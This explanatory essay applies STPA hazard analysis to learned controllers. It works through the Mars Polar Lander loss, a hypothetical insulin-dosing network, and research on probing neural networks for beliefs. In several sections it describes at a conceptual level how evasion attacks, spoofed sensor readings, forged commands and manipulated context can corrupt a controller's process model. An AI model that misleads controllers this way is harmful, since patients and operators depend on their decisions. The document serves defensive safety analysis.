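# How adversarial inputs corrupt the process model of a learned controller

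## Control loops, process models and learned controllers

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that identifies how a system could do harm before it does any. Older methods, such as the fault tree, start from parts that break and trace how one breakage leads to another. STPA starts from the controller, which is whatever should keep the system within safe limits, such as a computer, a pilot or a manager. On this view, a loss happens because a controller gave a wrong command or failed to give a needed one, which is possible even when every part is working. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the underlying theory, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the method in a handbook for practitioners.

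A controller can issue a wrong command for several reasons. Here we are concerned with cases where it acts sensibly on a picture of the situation that does not match the world. Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents most often come from such mismatches, especially accidents in which sound components interact badly.

### The control loop

In a control loop, a controller issues control actions, or commands, to a controlled process and receives feedback about the process, usually through sensors. With a household thermostat, the process is the temperature of the room, the control action is switching the heater on or off, and the feedback is the thermometer reading.

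Leveson and Thomas distinguish a controller's control algorithm from its process model. The control algorithm decides which control actions to take. It bases those decisions on the process model, which is the controller's set of internal beliefs about the controlled process and about other parts of the system or its surroundings. Feedback updates the process model, sometimes along with other information. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a mind. A thermostat's belief that the room is at 18 degrees is a stored number. Engineers usually call a human controller's process model a mental model, and they analyze it in the same way.

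The process model comes from control theory, where controlling a process requires a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. Leveson notes that a thermostat's model may contain only the current temperature, the desired temperature and perhaps a few laws about how temperature changes. An air traffic control system needs a very large model. She expects both models to include the required relationships among the variables (the control laws), the current state of the process and the ways the process can change state.

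The state belief is the part of the process model about the current state, such as "the room is at 18 degrees". The dynamics model is the part about how the process behaves, such as "the heater warms the room by two degrees an hour". A single bad reading can spoil a state belief, and the next good reading may repair it. A fault in the dynamics model usually comes from the design and persists however many good readings follow.

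A process model can include beliefs that nobody has written down as statements. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the PID controller, a common industrial type that computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a constant. They treat these terms as beliefs about the dynamics of the process. If the constants do not suit the process, the controller may overshoot or oscillate, and an STPA analyst records that as a flaw in the process model.

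### The four steps

Analysts begin by naming the losses that stakeholders will not accept, such as death or the failure of a mission. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. In the second step, they draw the control structure, a diagram of the system's control loops with the controllers of greatest authority at the top. An arrow in this diagram shows that a command or feedback can travel along that path, but the command may not take effect and the feedback may be false.

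In the third step the analysts go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- the controller does not provide an action that safety requires;
- it provides an action that leads to a hazard;
- it provides a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops the action too soon or continues it too long.

Each unsafe control action is written as a sentence that gives its source, type, action and context, followed by a reference to the hazard in brackets. One of the handbook's examples, for an aircraft's automatic brakes, is "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff". The source is the Autobrake controller in the brake system control unit (BSCU), the type is "provides", the action is the brake command, and the context is a normal takeoff. The context is needed to show why the command is unsafe, since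 the device's purpose is to brake.

The context of an unsafe action must give the true state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. Leveson and Thomas mark as incorrect a version in which Autobrake brakes "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The false belief is one possible cause of the unsafe action, and causes belong to the fourth step. An analyst who writes one cause into the action rules out the others before looking for them.

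The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might be carried out badly. An unsafe action can result from a physical failure of the controller, an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, or an inadequate process model. If the process model is at fault, the analyst must also explain the cause, such as false feedback or a misreading of correct feedback.

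### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It turned to enter the atmosphere, lost contact with Earth as planned, and never regained it. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, when the flight computer had to shut down the descent engines immediately to avoid damaging the spacecraft.

John Casani chaired the board of inquiry at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission. His *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (Casani, 2000) reconstructs the probable sequence. The legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the movement caused a brief false signal in the touchdown sensors. The software accepted a signal as genuine if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and ground tests showed that most of these false signals lasted long enough. The software should have ignored any signal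 that arrived before touchdown sensing began at an altitude of 40 metres, but it kept the early one. At 40 metres it would have treated the stored signal as a touchdown and cut the engines.

The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity is roughly 3.7 metres per second squared, so after falling 40 metres without thrust, the lander would hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

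*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) maps the accident onto the control loop. The unsafe control action was the computer's command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft was in the air. The computer's process model contained the belief "on the ground" because vibration of the legs had produced a touchdown indication in flight. The rule that engines go off after landing was sound, but the state belief was false and persisted after the signal that had produced it ended.

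Thomas also states that every component performed exactly as designed: the vibration was within its specification, the sensors sent the signal they had to send, and the computer shut down the engines as specified. The investigators were more critical of the software. Casani told Congress that the part meant to ignore early signals was "not properly implemented", and JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) also found that the software did not behave as intended. Leveson and Thomas write that engineers expected the legs to produce false signals on deployment but that this expectation never reached the software requirements, which probably reconciles the two accounts. They add that the programmers had started the sensing early to even out the load on the processor. The software could therefore conform to its written requirements and still defeat the purpose behind them. "Working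 as specified" is fair in that narrow sense, which is enough for the point about STPA because a search for broken parts would have found nothing.

Before the landing, a team of senior JPL engineers had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but they had no concerns after the contractor described how the software was designed and tested. The ground tests did not expose the problem either. Spaceflight Now reported that a design error had left the touchdown sensors wrongly wired in a full-scale test of the landing gear, and they produced no signals when the legs deployed.

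All of this is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The JPL board considered six other causes plausible, though it had little doubt about the engines.

### What STPA-Sec adds

The lander's crash was accidental, but a saboteur who fed the computer a false touchdown signal would have caused the same error in its process model and the same command. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to losses that an adversary causes. Analysts identify losses, draw the control structure and list unsafe control actions as before. The procedure changes only in the writing of loss scenarios, where analysts also ask how an adversary could inject, spoof, alter or intercept the feedback, or plant a flaw in the control algorithm. For example, an aircraft's brakes may stay off after landing because the controller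 has received no sign of touchdown. Leveson and Thomas extend this scenario with an adversary who fakes a low wheel speed, blocks the true reading or cuts power to the sensors. Young and Leveson's larger change is to focus less on the threat and more on the structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable, although how far an analyst can ignore the attacker's intent is disputed.

### Learned controllers

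Programmers wrote the lander's rule as code. In such code, a reviewer can find the variable that records touchdown and the line that tests it, and ask what happens if the variable is wrong. A learned controller chooses its actions wholly or partly with a trained neural network, which contains no such line for a reviewer to examine.

A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes σ(Wx + b), where W and b are adjustable numbers called weights and biases, and σ is a simple operation such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is a list of numbers called activations, which becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, which in a controller may be a prediction about the process or the action to take.

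Engineers choose the arrangement of layers, collect examples and define a measure of error E, and a training program sets the weights. It runs the examples through the network, calculates how E would change with each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces E. The update is θ ← θ − η∇E(θ), where θ is all the weights and biases together and η is the step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times or more. The error may be the gap between the network's output and an expert's action in the same situation, or between a forecast and what the process then did. In reinforcement learning, which has no correct answers to copy, the controller tries out actions, often in a simulator, and training makes the actions that earned a high score more likely.

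The engineers choose the data and the objective, and training produces the rule that maps readings to actions. The rule may be excellent, but it exists only as a large collection of numbers, and no one ever had to state what the controller should treat as true.

Attackers can mislead such a controller in several ways. In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses an input at run time to make a trained model give a wrong output. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or data channel false signals about the process, and it works on a thermostat as well as on a neural network. Manipulated context is text, documents, tool results or stored memories that an attacker has altered to mislead a language-model agent, a program that uses a neural network trained on text to choose its actions.

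### The insulin controller

Insulin is a hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or none and must get it from outside the body. Suppose a patient wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and a learned controller sets the doses. The controlled process is the patient's glucose, the feedback is a reading every few minutes, and the control action is a dose of insulin. The loss to prevent is death or injury. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which causes harm over hours or years. Too much can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness far sooner, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, which keeps acting for hours.

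Each type of unsafe control action has a counterpart here:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not provide insulin when the patient's glucose is high |
| Provided | The controller provides insulin when the patient's glucose is low |
| Wrong time or order | The controller provides the dose for a meal long after the patient has eaten |
| Wrong duration | The controller continues a raised infusion after the patient's glucose has returned to normal |

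In the second, "the controller provides insulin when the patient's glucose is low", "low" describes the patient's actual blood glucose, regardless of what the sensor reports or what happens inside the controller.

The controller comes in two versions. In the first, the network takes in recent glucose readings, insulin doses and meals, and puts out a predicted glucose level. A fixed rule, which engineers wrote by hand, turns the prediction into a dose. A much simplified rule might be

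dose = max(0, (predicted glucose − 120) / 50),

with glucose in milligrams per decilitre. The target is 120, and 50 is the fall that the engineers expect from one unit of insulin. If the prediction is 220, the rule gives two units. If it is 80, the rule gives none. Now let the patient's true glucose be 65, which is low, while the network predicts 220. The patient gets two units, enough by the rule's own reckoning to bring glucose down by 100.

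This version resembles the lander. The prediction is a number that an analyst can read, log and compare with a blood test, and Leveson and Thomas explicitly count predictions among a controller's beliefs. The dosing rule has no other information, so the predicted level serves as its belief about the state. The dynamics model is harder to locate. Part of it is the figure of 50 in the rule, and the rest is somewhere in the weights, in whatever regularities about meals and insulin the predictor learned in training.

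The second version takes the same inputs, but its network outputs the dose directly. If it again delivers two units to the same patient, whose true glucose is 65, the log shows the input readings and the dose but no glucose estimate in between. An analyst could still write that the controller believed the patient's glucose was high, just as Thomas writes that the lander's computer believed it was on the ground. The statement about the lander refers to a touchdown indication held in software. It is much less clear what the statement about the controller refers to in the network, or how anyone would find out that it was false.

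STPA would attribute either overdose to a flawed process model. Does that explanation hold when the controller is a neural network and an attacker has caused the flaw through an evasion attack, spoofed sensor data or manipulated context?

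## Whether a neural network has a process model

An analyst who writes that the insulin controller "believed the patient's glucose was high" could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. Whether the claim is true also depends on the version of the controller. The forecasting controller predicts a glucose level and passes it to a fixed dosing rule, while the direct controller outputs the dose itself.

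### Three senses of belief

A network has an explicit belief that P if it outputs P and the rest of the controller acts on that output. It has a represented belief that P if a probe (a small model trained to detect a given fact from a network's activations) detects P, and if changing the activations that carry P changes the action to match. It has an attributed belief that P if assuming that it believes P explains what it does.

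The forecasting controller explicitly represents the patient's glucose levels in its predictions. These numbers can be called glucose predictions because engineers trained the network to reduce the difference between them and the patient's actual glucose. If they had instead trained the network and the dosing rule together to produce good doses, the network's output would not have had to match the glucose scale. It might have been 30 points too high for patients who need more insulin, because training would have evaluated only the dose.

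The direct controller has no explicit beliefs about glucose, since its only output is an action.

Either network could contain represented beliefs, but only experiments on its activations would show whether it does. In the forecasting controller, the represented and explicit beliefs might differ. For example, a middle layer could encode 65 while the last layer outputs 220. The dosing rule receives only the output, so 220 is the belief that explains the dose, and the 65 is a clue to where the error arose.

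People can attribute beliefs to both controllers, and to almost anything else. They say, for example, that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, and it often predicts behaviour well. But it creates a problem for a hazard analyst, because several beliefs may explain the same dose equally well.

### One dose, two explanations

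Let y stand for everything the controller receives: readings, past doses and meals. In a controller that engineers have designed in two parts,

b = g(y) and u = k(b),

where g forms a belief b from the inputs and the control algorithm k turns that belief into an action u. Training gives the direct controller only

u = f(y).

To attribute beliefs to this controller, an analyst has to split f into a g and a k such that k(g(y)) = f(y) for every y. Many pairs satisfy this condition. At one extreme, g passes on the inputs unchanged and k computes the dose. At the other, g computes the dose and k outputs it unchanged. The analyst can also turn any pair into a new one by taking a reversible relabelling h of the beliefs and setting g′(y) = h(g(y)) and k′(b) = k(h⁻¹(b)). The new pair produces the same dose as the old one on every input, so f does not identify g and k, however much data about inputs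 and doses the analyst collects.

Here is a case where the choice matters. Suppose y contains an accurate glucose reading r and a record m of whether the patient has just logged a meal. Tests show that the direct controller gives two units whenever there is a meal, and otherwise follows the rule max(0, (r − 120) / 50). A patient whose glucose is 65 logs a meal and gets two units at once, although the low glucose needed treating first. Two accounts fit:

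| | False belief, sound rule | True belief, bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, g(y) | 220 if there is a meal, otherwise r | r and m, both correct |
| Rule, k(b) | max(0, (b − 120) / 50) | 2 if there is a meal, otherwise max(0, (r − 120) / 50) |
| At r = 65 with a meal | Believes 220, gives 2 units | Believes 65, gives 2 units |

The false-belief and bad-rule accounts predict the same dose here and in every other case. STPA still treats them as different loss scenarios, because the first involves an inadequate process model and the second an inadequate control algorithm. An engineer who accepts the false-belief account will try to improve the controller's estimate of glucose. On the bad-rule account that estimate was already right, so the engineer should look at what training rewarded.

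Intuitions about which beliefs and rules are plausible are unreliable for a controller under attack, because attackers look for inputs on which a network behaves implausibly. Most people would probably prefer the bad-rule account because a belief that jumps to 220 at every meal seems contrived, but that preference depends on these intuitions.

The forecasting controller avoids this problem because engineers wrote k and the log records b, but a smaller version remains inside the forecast. The log shows only the total, so a forecast of 220 could come from either a false state belief or a faulty dynamics model. The network might wrongly estimate present glucose at 200 and predict that the meal will add 20, or it might correctly estimate glucose at 65 but wrongly predict that the meal will add 155.

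An analyst needs information beyond the inputs and actions to break such ties. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods that start from different information. A planner needs a model and a goal to work out a policy, a rule for choosing actions, like f. Inverse reinforcement learning needs the policy and a model to work out the goal. The paper's own method needs the policy and the goal to work out the model.

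### Whether good control requires a model

If no controller could do its job without a model, then every competent learned controller would have one, whether or not anyone could find it. The best-known argument for this comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They wrote S for the events in the system, R for the regulator's actions and Z for the outcomes that the two produce together. A regulator is optimal, on their definition, if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

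H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as small as possible. Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are and is zero when the same one always occurs. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator picks its action as a function of the state of the system, R = h(S).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more likely outcome would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator was not optimal. Every action that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one such action in each state.

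The "model" of the title is only the function h. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but call them unnecessarily complex. Richens and colleagues object that h could be constant. A pump that delivered the same dose in every state would then count as a model of the patient if no other policy gave less varied outcomes. In an online discussion of a proposed repair, *fixing the good regulator theorem*, one commenter said that low entropy need not be good, since a regulator could achieve it by doing nothing while the streets reliably filled with rubbish. Another replied that Conant and Ashby had defined success as regularity and never claimed more. The reply is fair to the paper, but it limits how far the theorem applies to insulin dosing, because a controller that held every patient's glucose at exactly 40 would minimize entropy while endangering them all.

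Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, preserve part of the idea by redefining "model". They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. They prove that an observer can interpret any such agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as sensor inputs arrive. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities attached, such as "glucose is between 70 and 180". The theorem gives a rigorous basis for attributing beliefs under few assumptions, but the beliefs depend partly on the observer. Another observer may attribute different beliefs to the same agent, and the model may be trivial.

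Richens and colleagues set out to prove a stronger claim, that a sufficiently general agent must have learned how its environment works. "World model" has no settled meaning, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from predictors of dynamics to video generators. Here it means an estimate of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, which is a dynamics model in STPA's terms.

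Their agent receives a goal along with the history of states and chooses an action. Goals can have many steps, and n is the largest number of steps, or sub-goals, that the agent can handle. On every such goal it must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can query this agent can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07.

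The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to take action a in state s, say, a hundred times. It meets the first goal if it ends up in s′ at most k times, and the second if it ends up there more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent pursues the likelier one. If k is raised from zero and the agent switches goals at around 70, then P, the probability that a leads from s to s′, is about 0.7. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some of the goals.

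The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose workings never change and in which every state is reachable from every other. But a patient's response to insulin changes with illness and exercise, and a sensor measures blood glucose imperfectly. More fundamentally, the insulin controller has one built-in goal, so nobody can offer it the choices the method depends on. Richens and colleagues also prove, in the other direction, that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, the probabilities cannot be learned from its policy. Neither result settles whether the insulin controller has a process model, because it has to look hours ahead but lacks the variety of goals that the main theorem requires.

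*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they observe only in part, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes calls the extension somewhat counterintuitive because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can do as well as possible by first deciding which goal is more likely and then moving at random. The goals refer to the real, hidden states, so it may reach the goal without knowing it. If the goals were about observations instead, an optimal agent might need no knowledge of the hidden states. A dosing controller is closer to this case if training scores it on sensor readings.

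Two other limits matter more for studying attacks. First, the method recovers a dynamics model but not the agent's state beliefs, which are what a false reading corrupts. In the original theorem the agent sees the true state, so a false state belief cannot arise. Second, the proof assumes that the agent is competent, and a successful attack makes it behave incompetently. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, right or wrong, but it assumes that the agent has such a model and acts almost optimally by it. In the worked example, we would have to assume that the agent's rule is sound in order to infer its false belief.

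### Good predictions without a coherent model

Experiments show that a trained network can perform a task well without a coherent model of it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn. The researchers then tested whether the networks represented location consistently. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same junction, and distinguish between routes that lead to different junctions. The networks often failed. A street map reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that do not exist. The networks also became much less reliable when forced to take detours.

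In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the orbits of simulated planets, which it did accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. The forces it output did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and different samples of data implied different laws.

These results are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because a network that cannot handle a detour lacks the general competence that the theorem assumes. But they do show that accurate forecasts on ordinary data are weak evidence that a network has a coherent dynamics model. A glucose forecaster could perform well on most days and still give different forecasts after two histories that leave the patient in the same condition, with the same glucose and the same amount of active insulin. An attacker with some control over the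 history could exploit the difference.

### Probes and interventions

The remaining way to choose between the accounts of the wrong dose is to open the network. To build a linear probe for glucose, a researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the patient's true glucose is known and records the activations a at some layer, which form a list of numbers. The researcher then finds the weights w and constant c for which

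estimate = w·a + c

comes closest to the true values, and checks the estimate on new cases. If it is accurate, information about glucose is present at that layer in a simple form. The network might still make no use of it.

An intervention tests for use. Replacing a with

a′ = a + (Δ / (w·w)) w

raises the probe's estimate by exactly Δ. The researcher lets the remaining layers run on a′ and watches the dose. Suppose that the probe reads 220 at the moment of the wrong dose, and that lowering it by 155 brings the dose to zero. This would support the false-belief account. If the probe reads 65, and the dose stays at two units whatever value the researcher writes in, the bad-rule account looks better. Inputs and doses alone could never have separated the two.

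The classic experiments of this kind used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Linear probes recovered the positions of the pieces poorly. Probes with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same method on a network with random weights. When the researchers altered the network's activations so that the probe output a different board, the predicted moves changed to match that board, even if no legal game could produce it.

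*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that linear probes were enough if they were trained to classify squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher has used different categories from the network.

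Othello networks predict moves but do not control anything. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied similar methods to an agent that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, linear probes could decode the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Writing a different route into the activations could make the agent follow that route. This agent is closer to the direct controller, which might also learn from reward alone. However, the probes found a plan, including its expected effects on the boxes. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a network represents a state it has to infer.

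A powerful probe may itself compute the fact from scattered cues. Richens and colleagues note that this leaves it unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two jointly. A probe is also fitted to one network in one setting and may fail in another. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a language model treated a statement as true, and found that they could fail on simple negations of the statements used to train them.

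Attacks make a probe's results harder to interpret. In ordinary data, the sensor reading and the patient's glucose nearly always agree, so a probe labeled "glucose is 220" may have learned to detect "the reading is 220" instead. When someone falsifies the reading, it no longer matches the patient's glucose, and the analyst needs to know which of the two the probe detects. The remedy is to train the probe on data that includes cases in which the sensor and blood test disagree, but such cases are scarce, and an attacker may produce a kind of disagreement that none of them resembles.

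Researchers usually accept that a representation is a belief if intervening to change it makes the network act as though the world had changed. Richens and colleagues point out that this test risks circularity, because it presupposes an agent that responds competently to changes in its model. In the bad-rule account, for example, the controller gives two units after a meal whatever it believes about glucose, so the test would miss a true belief on those occasions. The researcher would have to repeat the test on inputs without a meal to find it.

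Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what else a representation needs before it deserves the name of belief. They wrote about language models and proposed four standards, which a system can meet to different degrees, but the standards carry over to a controller fairly easily:

- accuracy: the representation of glucose is generally right, so that an occasional wrong value counts as an error about glucose and not as a measure of something else;
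- coherence: it fits with the network's other representations, so that "below 70" and "above 200" are not both present;
- uniformity: the same pattern of activations stands for glucose at night, after meals and during exercise;
- use: the dose depends on it.

Combining a probe with an intervention mainly tests whether a representation is accurate and whether the network uses it. Uniformity, meaning that the same representation holds across conditions, deserves more attention than safety work usually gives it, because an analyst who finds a representation of glucose in daytime data will want to rely on it at night.

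### What safety analysts have called the process model

People who apply STPA to learned controllers have had to fill in the box marked "process model" without settling whether a neural network has such a model, and they have done so in different ways.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the term broadly, for a description of the control loop that includes its goal, its means of action and its means of observation. It also sets the condition that the controller "must be or contain a model of the process". The words "be or" recall Conant and Ashby and make the condition easy to meet. If the direct controller is the model, then its model is f, and a false belief is the same thing as a wrong dose. Dobbe's main example concerns what a model leaves out, which is easier to establish because an analyst can find it by reading the design, without examining any activations.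 In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an automated risk classification system played a part, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the model should have included the effects of a wrong accusation on a family's finances and health.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, analyzed a planned flight test in which a neural network would steer one aircraft into formation with another, supervised by a separate safety filter and a human pilot. They suggest that a traditional controller's process model might be some form of estimation and a human's might be a mental model, but they don't suggest an equivalent for the network. They say the network might issue an unsafe command because its training ignored safety constraints. They list false estimates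 of the aircraft's state separately, as errors in the sensors that feed the network.

In the symbols used above, this means that g passes on the inputs unchanged and k is the whole network. This choice is workable and lets the analyst avoid speculating about hidden beliefs, but it rules out by definition the possibility that the network receives a correct input and forms a false belief from it. That omission mattered little for Hobbs and colleagues, who assumed an environment without adversaries for the flight test, but it would matter more in an analysis of evasion attacks.

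*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) is the closest work to the running example, because one of its three case studies is a reinforcement-learning system for insulin dosing. For eight months, the lead author met monthly with two researchers in the field, one of whom had developed such algorithms. Rismani and colleagues treat the learned agent as a controller and define a process model as the controller's internal model of its environment. But across the case studies, the people involved reported that they could see little of what the networks had learned and had little control over it. The incorrect mental models the paper describes belong to human users, such as a physician who does not understand why an alarm has sounded.

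*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct definition of an AI controller's process model, which is what initial training and any later adjustment have taught the controller about how the controlled process behaves. The paper then restricts its study to human controllers, so the definition goes untested. The definition captures the dynamics model well, since everything a network has learned about insulin and meals came from training. But it leaves out the controller's estimate of the current state, which depends on the latest inputs. An attacker who falsifies a glucose reading doesn't change the network's weights, so by this definition the process model would be as good as before, even while the pump delivered insulin to a patient whose glucose was 65.

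## False feedback and misread feedback

A pump may deliver insulin to a patient whose glucose is 65 because the readings are wrong, or because the controller misinterprets correct readings. The overdose is the same, but engineers would fix the two problems in different places, and attackers cause them in different ways. John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the STPA handbook, has developed a way of writing loss scenarios that distinguishes them from the start.

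### Four classes of scenario

Users of STPA told Thomas that its third step gave them a strict sentence form for unsafe control actions, while the fourth, writing loss scenarios, felt ad hoc. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds by deriving four short scenarios from each unsafe control action. For "the controller provides insulin when the patient's glucose is low", they are:

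| Class | Scenario |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The readings correctly indicate that glucose is low, but the controller provides insulin |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | Glucose is low, but the readings do not adequately indicate it |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The controller does not provide insulin, but the patient receives it |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The patient receives no insulin, but glucose falls as if they had |

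An attacker could cause Class 3 by sending the pump a forged command, and hard exercise could cause Class 4. In both cases the controller's process model may be entirely correct, whereas Classes 1 and 2 involve errors in that model.

Thomas treats each part of the loop as a function with a known input and a known output, and asks how that input could produce that output. In Class 2, the part is the feedback path. For Mars Polar Lander, the input is a spacecraft in the air and the output is a touchdown signal. If the sensor worked as specified, it must have picked up vibration above its threshold. The analyst can then ask the engineers what might shake the legs that hard during the descent, and an obvious answer is that the legs were unfolding.

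The lander accident involved both classes, at different moments. The false touchdown signal belongs to Class 2. By 40 metres the sensors would have correctly shown that the lander was still in the air, so cutting the engines on the stored signal belongs to Class 1. Thomas derives a requirement from the Class 1 scenario that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing indication. The real software lacked this requirement. An attacker could exploit a similar gap by falsifying a reading for a few seconds and then leaving the channel alone.

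Thomas reports that the method revealed overlooked scenarios in every project that used it, including flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. Most of these projects were MIT theses or collaborations with MIT. He acknowledges that the additional rules take longer to teach.

### Inside the controller

Thomas uses a generic model of a controller to explain a Class 1 scenario. In the model, a stage called interpretation uses feedback and other information to update the process model. Decision making, his broader term for the control algorithm, then selects an action based on the process model, the controller's responsibilities (the results it is supposed to achieve), and its current state or mode.

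Suppose a glucose reading of 65 is correct and the controller gives two units of insulin. Interpretation is at fault if the controller rejects the reading as a glitch and keeps an older, higher value in its process model. Decision making is at fault if the process model has the correct low value but the controller gives a fixed dose after every meal. The fault could also lie in the controller's assigned responsibility, if the designers asked only for a good average, or in its mode, if it has fallen back on repeating its last dose.

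Interpretation corresponds to g in the previous section, and decision making corresponds to k. For the direct controller, we can't separate the two using inputs and doses alone. Assigning a scenario to Class 1 therefore only places the cause inside the controller. To say that the controller misread the feedback, we also need evidence that it held a false belief.

Thomas also specifies that a Class 1 analysis stops at the controller's boundary. The analyst identifies which inputs would lead the controller to the unsafe action and leaves the source of those inputs to Class 2. This rule matters because Class 1 requires only one input to be correct, so the others may be false. Suppose the glucose reading is a correct 65 but an attacker has logged a meal that the patient never ate. The Class 1 analysis identifies the meal record as the input that prompted the dose, and a Class 2 analysis then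 examines how a false meal could get into the record.

A controller can misread feedback even when nobody is attacking it. In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour, so it was still about 110 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The sensors had evidently supplied enough data to show that something was there, so the system probably failed to interpret the data correctly. Its decision making also contributed, because the design ruled out emergency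 braking to soften a crash and relied on the human operator, who was distracted by her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

### Would a competent reader have been misled?

Thomas's templates leave the analyst to judge whether a picture or series of readings that an attacker has altered still correctly indicates the context. A practical test is whether a competent reader of the same input would also have been misled. If so, the feedback was false. If the reader would have got it right but the controller formed a false belief, the controller misread the feedback.

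The reader has to see exactly what the controller receives, so a bystander with a clear view of the road doesn't qualify. The reader knows what each input is meant to measure and how accurate it usually is, has as much time as needed, and has no inside knowledge of an attack.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, a companion set of slides, calls the feedback adequate in Class 1 and inadequate in Class 2. Adequate feedback need not be exact. No sensor is exact, so a stricter standard would put almost every accident in Class 2. Suppose that an attacker shifts each pixel in a photograph of a stop sign by two or three brightness levels out of 255, in a pattern designed to mislead the network. Every pixel may now be wrong, but anyone can still see a stop sign. The feedback is therefore adequate, and a controller that takes it for a speed limit sign has misread it.

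Whether feedback is adequate also depends on the context in the unsafe control action. Suppose that context is low glucose, defined as below 70, and the patient's true glucose is 65. A reading of 61 is wrong but adequate, because it still shows that glucose is low. A reading of 110 is inadequate, because it indicates that glucose is not low. A reading of 74 is borderline, because someone who knows that the sensor is often off by ten points would not rule out low glucose.

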